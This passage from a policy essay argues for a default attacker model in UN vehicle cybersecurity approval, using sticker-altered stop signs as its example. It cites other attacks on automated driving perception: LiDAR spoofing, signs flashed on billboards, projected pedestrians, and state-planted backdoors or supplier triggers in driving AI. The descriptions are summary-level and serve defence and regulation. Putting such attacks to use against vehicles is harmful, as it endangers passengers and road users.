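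The form would work best if regulators split it across three documents. Annex 5 could name altered road signs as a threat, which should rarely need revision. The interpretation document could specify the attacker's knowledge, equipment and number of designs, which will need revision often. An ISO document could explain how to print and mount a sticker and record the result, so that laboratories do it the same way.

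### Approval, self-certification and China's tests

An authority's power to refuse approval weakens if two authorities share the work. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified a manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and another approved the vehicle. Germany and four other countries proposed that one authority do both. Manufacturers' and suppliers' associations objected that a company using several authorities would need several approvals of the same management system. GRVA nevertheless adopted an amended version of the proposal in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. A single authority could compare the attacker in the company's general procedures with the one in the shuttle's risk assessment.

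In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Researchers may therefore be the first people outside the company to test its assumptions about attackers. In 2015, two researchers remotely affected a car's steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The NIS Cooperation Group, through which EU governments coordinate on cybersecurity, includes this case in its non-binding *Connected and Automated Vehicles EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026).

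A default could become a federal safety standard in the US, but US law requires such standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. A complete test with a pass mark fits these requirements better than a duty to consider a capable outsider. A test using stickers that the manufacturer can't see in advance might invite a legal challenge. When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation, it also asked how the US position could relate to future domestic action. Even without a federal standard, NHTSA could use a published default as a benchmark when it investigates a missed stop sign.

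China's mandatory national standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation No. 155, it requires a management system. It also sets technical requirements for the vehicle and describes how to test them. For example, a vehicle must verify the identity of its manufacturer's cloud platform, and a laboratory tests this. Two laboratories are more likely to agree about such a test than two authorities reading a risk assessment. But the requirements concern external connections, communications, software updates and data, so China would have to add a part to cover altered signs.

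### Objections and replies

A default may encourage companies to comply with its letter and do no more. The engineering body SAE has seen this kind of effect from an example in Annex 5, which lists authentication as a mitigation for false satellite positioning signals. In January 2023, SAE's expert told GRVA that the necessary cryptographic technology was not yet in broad production, according to the session report in UNECE's *UN R155* (2023). The British expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert accepted this but said that the example could become a requirement in practice, and that it already had for one component supplier. GRVA postponed the matter until May, a year after SAE had first raised it.

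That problem arose because the annex named a defence. A default that specifies the attacker and the required result would let the shuttle's manufacturer choose between a better camera and a stored list of stop signs. The draft's secret designs would guard against training the camera just to pass the test.

Attackers can see from a published default which attacks the test leaves out. If the test allows stickers on 20% of a sign, they could cover 25%. They would not learn whether 25% works on the shuttle, however, and published research would help them far more than the form. The NIS Cooperation Group apparently made a similar judgement. It published its 14 top risks with references to papers that demonstrate several of the attacks, but kept its rating methodology internal. A tester could also add a few runs just beyond each limit and report them to the authority without counting them towards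 the pass mark.

The objection that defaults become outdated is harder to answer. The working group found "802.11p" out of date about two years after Regulation No. 155 took effect. The draft form's exclusion of lasers could become outdated as quickly. It rests partly on the skill needed to aim at a moving vehicle, but the NIS Cooperation Group cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers spoofed the LiDAR of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. A manufacturer with its own threat model can respond to such a result within weeks, whereas an amendment to Annex 5 takes at least a year.

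Keeping the attacker's details in the interpretation document would shorten that delay, but only for new approvals. In May 2026 Germany asked GRVA what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and how vehicles stay safe if their manufacturer stops operating. Until GRVA answers, a revised default might not reach an old shuttle. A case-by-case threat model has the same weakness, since nobody will update it once the manufacturer has closed.

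A single default attacker can't suit every vehicle, as the UK's proposal on operators illustrates. Someone who breaks into an operator's workstation threatens the shuttle, but not a private car that takes no commands from an operator. A default could instead link each attacker to a feature of the vehicle. It would include the attacker with the stickers for every vehicle that reads signs, and the attacker at the workstation for every vehicle that an operator can command.

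A default might also shift responsibility away from the manufacturer. If the default requires only twelve sticker designs and a thirteenth causes a crash, the company could blame the standard. In the US, complying with a federal vehicle standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law. The UN text could
describe the default as a minimum and keep the existing duty to consider any other relevant risk. National courts would still decide how much weight to give that wording, so the UN text could not fully resolve this objection.

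### The cost of having no default

The EU assessment illustrates what can go wrong when the rules don't specify which attacks count. National experts identified 107 risks, and one of the top 14 is that an attacker changes how an ADS behaves "through adversarial techniques". All 14 were rated critical impact and medium likelihood, the highest combination of scores that occurred. The NIS Cooperation Group counts this risk among those that type approval addresses, provided that companies implement the rules adequately. Its reason is that the threat list in Regulation No. 155 "explicitly includes manipulation and spoofing of sensor inputs".

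That is a generous reading of Annex 5, which never mentions road signs. EU officials may therefore believe that the regulation already covers the stop sign, while the shuttle's manufacturer argues that it does not. An authority will ask for a sticker test only if it agrees with the officials. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 23 authorities have uploaded approvals to the UN's DETA database, and each could decide differently.

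The present arrangement also rewards companies that assume a convenient attacker. A company that assumes sticker attacks require confidential knowledge can skip the 420 approaches in the draft test, while a more cautious competitor pays to run them. A city choosing between their shuttles would see an approval and a claim of robustness for each, but could not compare them.

These drawbacks seem greater than those of a default. Careful drafting can largely address the problems of letter-only compliance, publication and differences between vehicles. But if each manufacturer chose a different attacker, their results would not be comparable, however careful each manufacturer was.

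### Keeping the default current

The default should be a minimum. The manufacturer would test the shuttle against the outsider with twelve designs and still have to explain which other attacks it had considered. To keep that explanation from becoming a formality, the authority could choose one attack beyond the default for a short trial. If the shuttle's model reads text, for example, the authority might hold up a misleading placard.

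Regulation No. 155 allowed justified departures for vehicle types first approved before 1 July 2024. If a mitigation listed in Annex 5 was not technically feasible, a manufacturer could use another appropriate one, provided it gave the authority its feasibility assessment. A departure from the default attacker could work the same way and also have an expiry date. The shuttle's exemption for its stored list of stop signs might end when the route changes, or when the company next renews its three-year cybersecurity certificate.

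Reviews could be scheduled around meetings that are already planned. The group responsible for the UN rules on ADS expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. A provisional default could go into the first round, and the results of the first tests could inform the second. The review should end in a decision to keep or change each number, so that a figure such as twelve designs doesn't stay in place only because nobody reconsidered it.

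Incident reports should trigger earlier reviews, but they can't be the only trigger. The NIS Cooperation Group finds no recorded attack that directly targeted a vehicle's onboard AI, and adds that such an attack would be difficult to prove. A default that changed only after a confirmed attack might therefore never change. GRVA could also agree to reconsider an exclusion whenever an independent team uses the excluded method to defeat a production vehicle. The draft form excludes projectors and screens. In 2020 researchers made a car's autopilot stop in the middle of the road by showing a road sign on a digital billboard for a split second. They also made it brake by projecting an image of a pedestrian onto the road. Under this rule, either result would have put the exclusion on GRVA's next agenda.

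Authorities could draw the draft's secret designs from a larger pool and publish a few practice stickers. Suppose the pool holds 40 designs and each test uses eight, in addition to the four that testers build for the vehicle's own defences. A manufacturer that has seen eight designs in an earlier test would recognise, on average, 1.6 of the next eight (8 × 8/40). If it did much better on the practice stickers than on the secret ones, that would suggest it had trained for the test.

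Keeping the sticker designs secret can make testing less fair. A manufacturer whose shuttle fails needs to see the sticker that caused the failure, so the authority would have to retire that design and replace it. Some draws will also be harder than others, which authorities could correct by trying every design on the same few reference cameras and balancing each draw by difficulty.

### State pressure and the limits of a default

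Some excluded attackers are far more capable than a person with a printer. The EU assessment's top risks include a hostile country forcing a vehicle maker or major supplier to hide malicious hardware, software or updates in its products, or altering an ADS during training so that it dangerously misreads a particular situation abroad. The NIS Cooperation Group considers such abuse unlikely but potentially devastating. The technical means can exist without the customer's knowledge. In 2025 a European bus operator found that its buses had an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop them remotely.

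A default for altered signs should exclude a malicious camera supplier, because a vehicle could handle all 420 approaches correctly even if its camera were built to respond to a trigger that only the supplier knows. The NIS Cooperation Group also concludes that type approval, which exists mainly for traffic safety, does not sufficiently address such suppliers, and that the companies implementing it lack the resources to counter state-backed threats.

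However, the exclusion should not cover every supplier under pressure. If a foreign government controls the shuttle's manufacturer, the manufacturer would be writing a threat model against itself, and an authority can't rely on that model. But if only the camera supplier is under pressure, an honest manufacturer can still defend the vehicle by inspecting updates before installing them, limiting what the camera can reach inside the vehicle, or buying from another supplier. The manufacturer's own risk assessment should therefore include that attacker.

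If it can't cover this risk, the form needs to name somebody else who will. The NIS Cooperation Group recommends that the European Commission and member states find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, and that member states have rules for restricting or excluding them. Governments don't have to follow these recommendations. Where a country has no such rules, the form should state that nobody covers this risk, and the hospital should ask who can update a shuttle's software before buying it.
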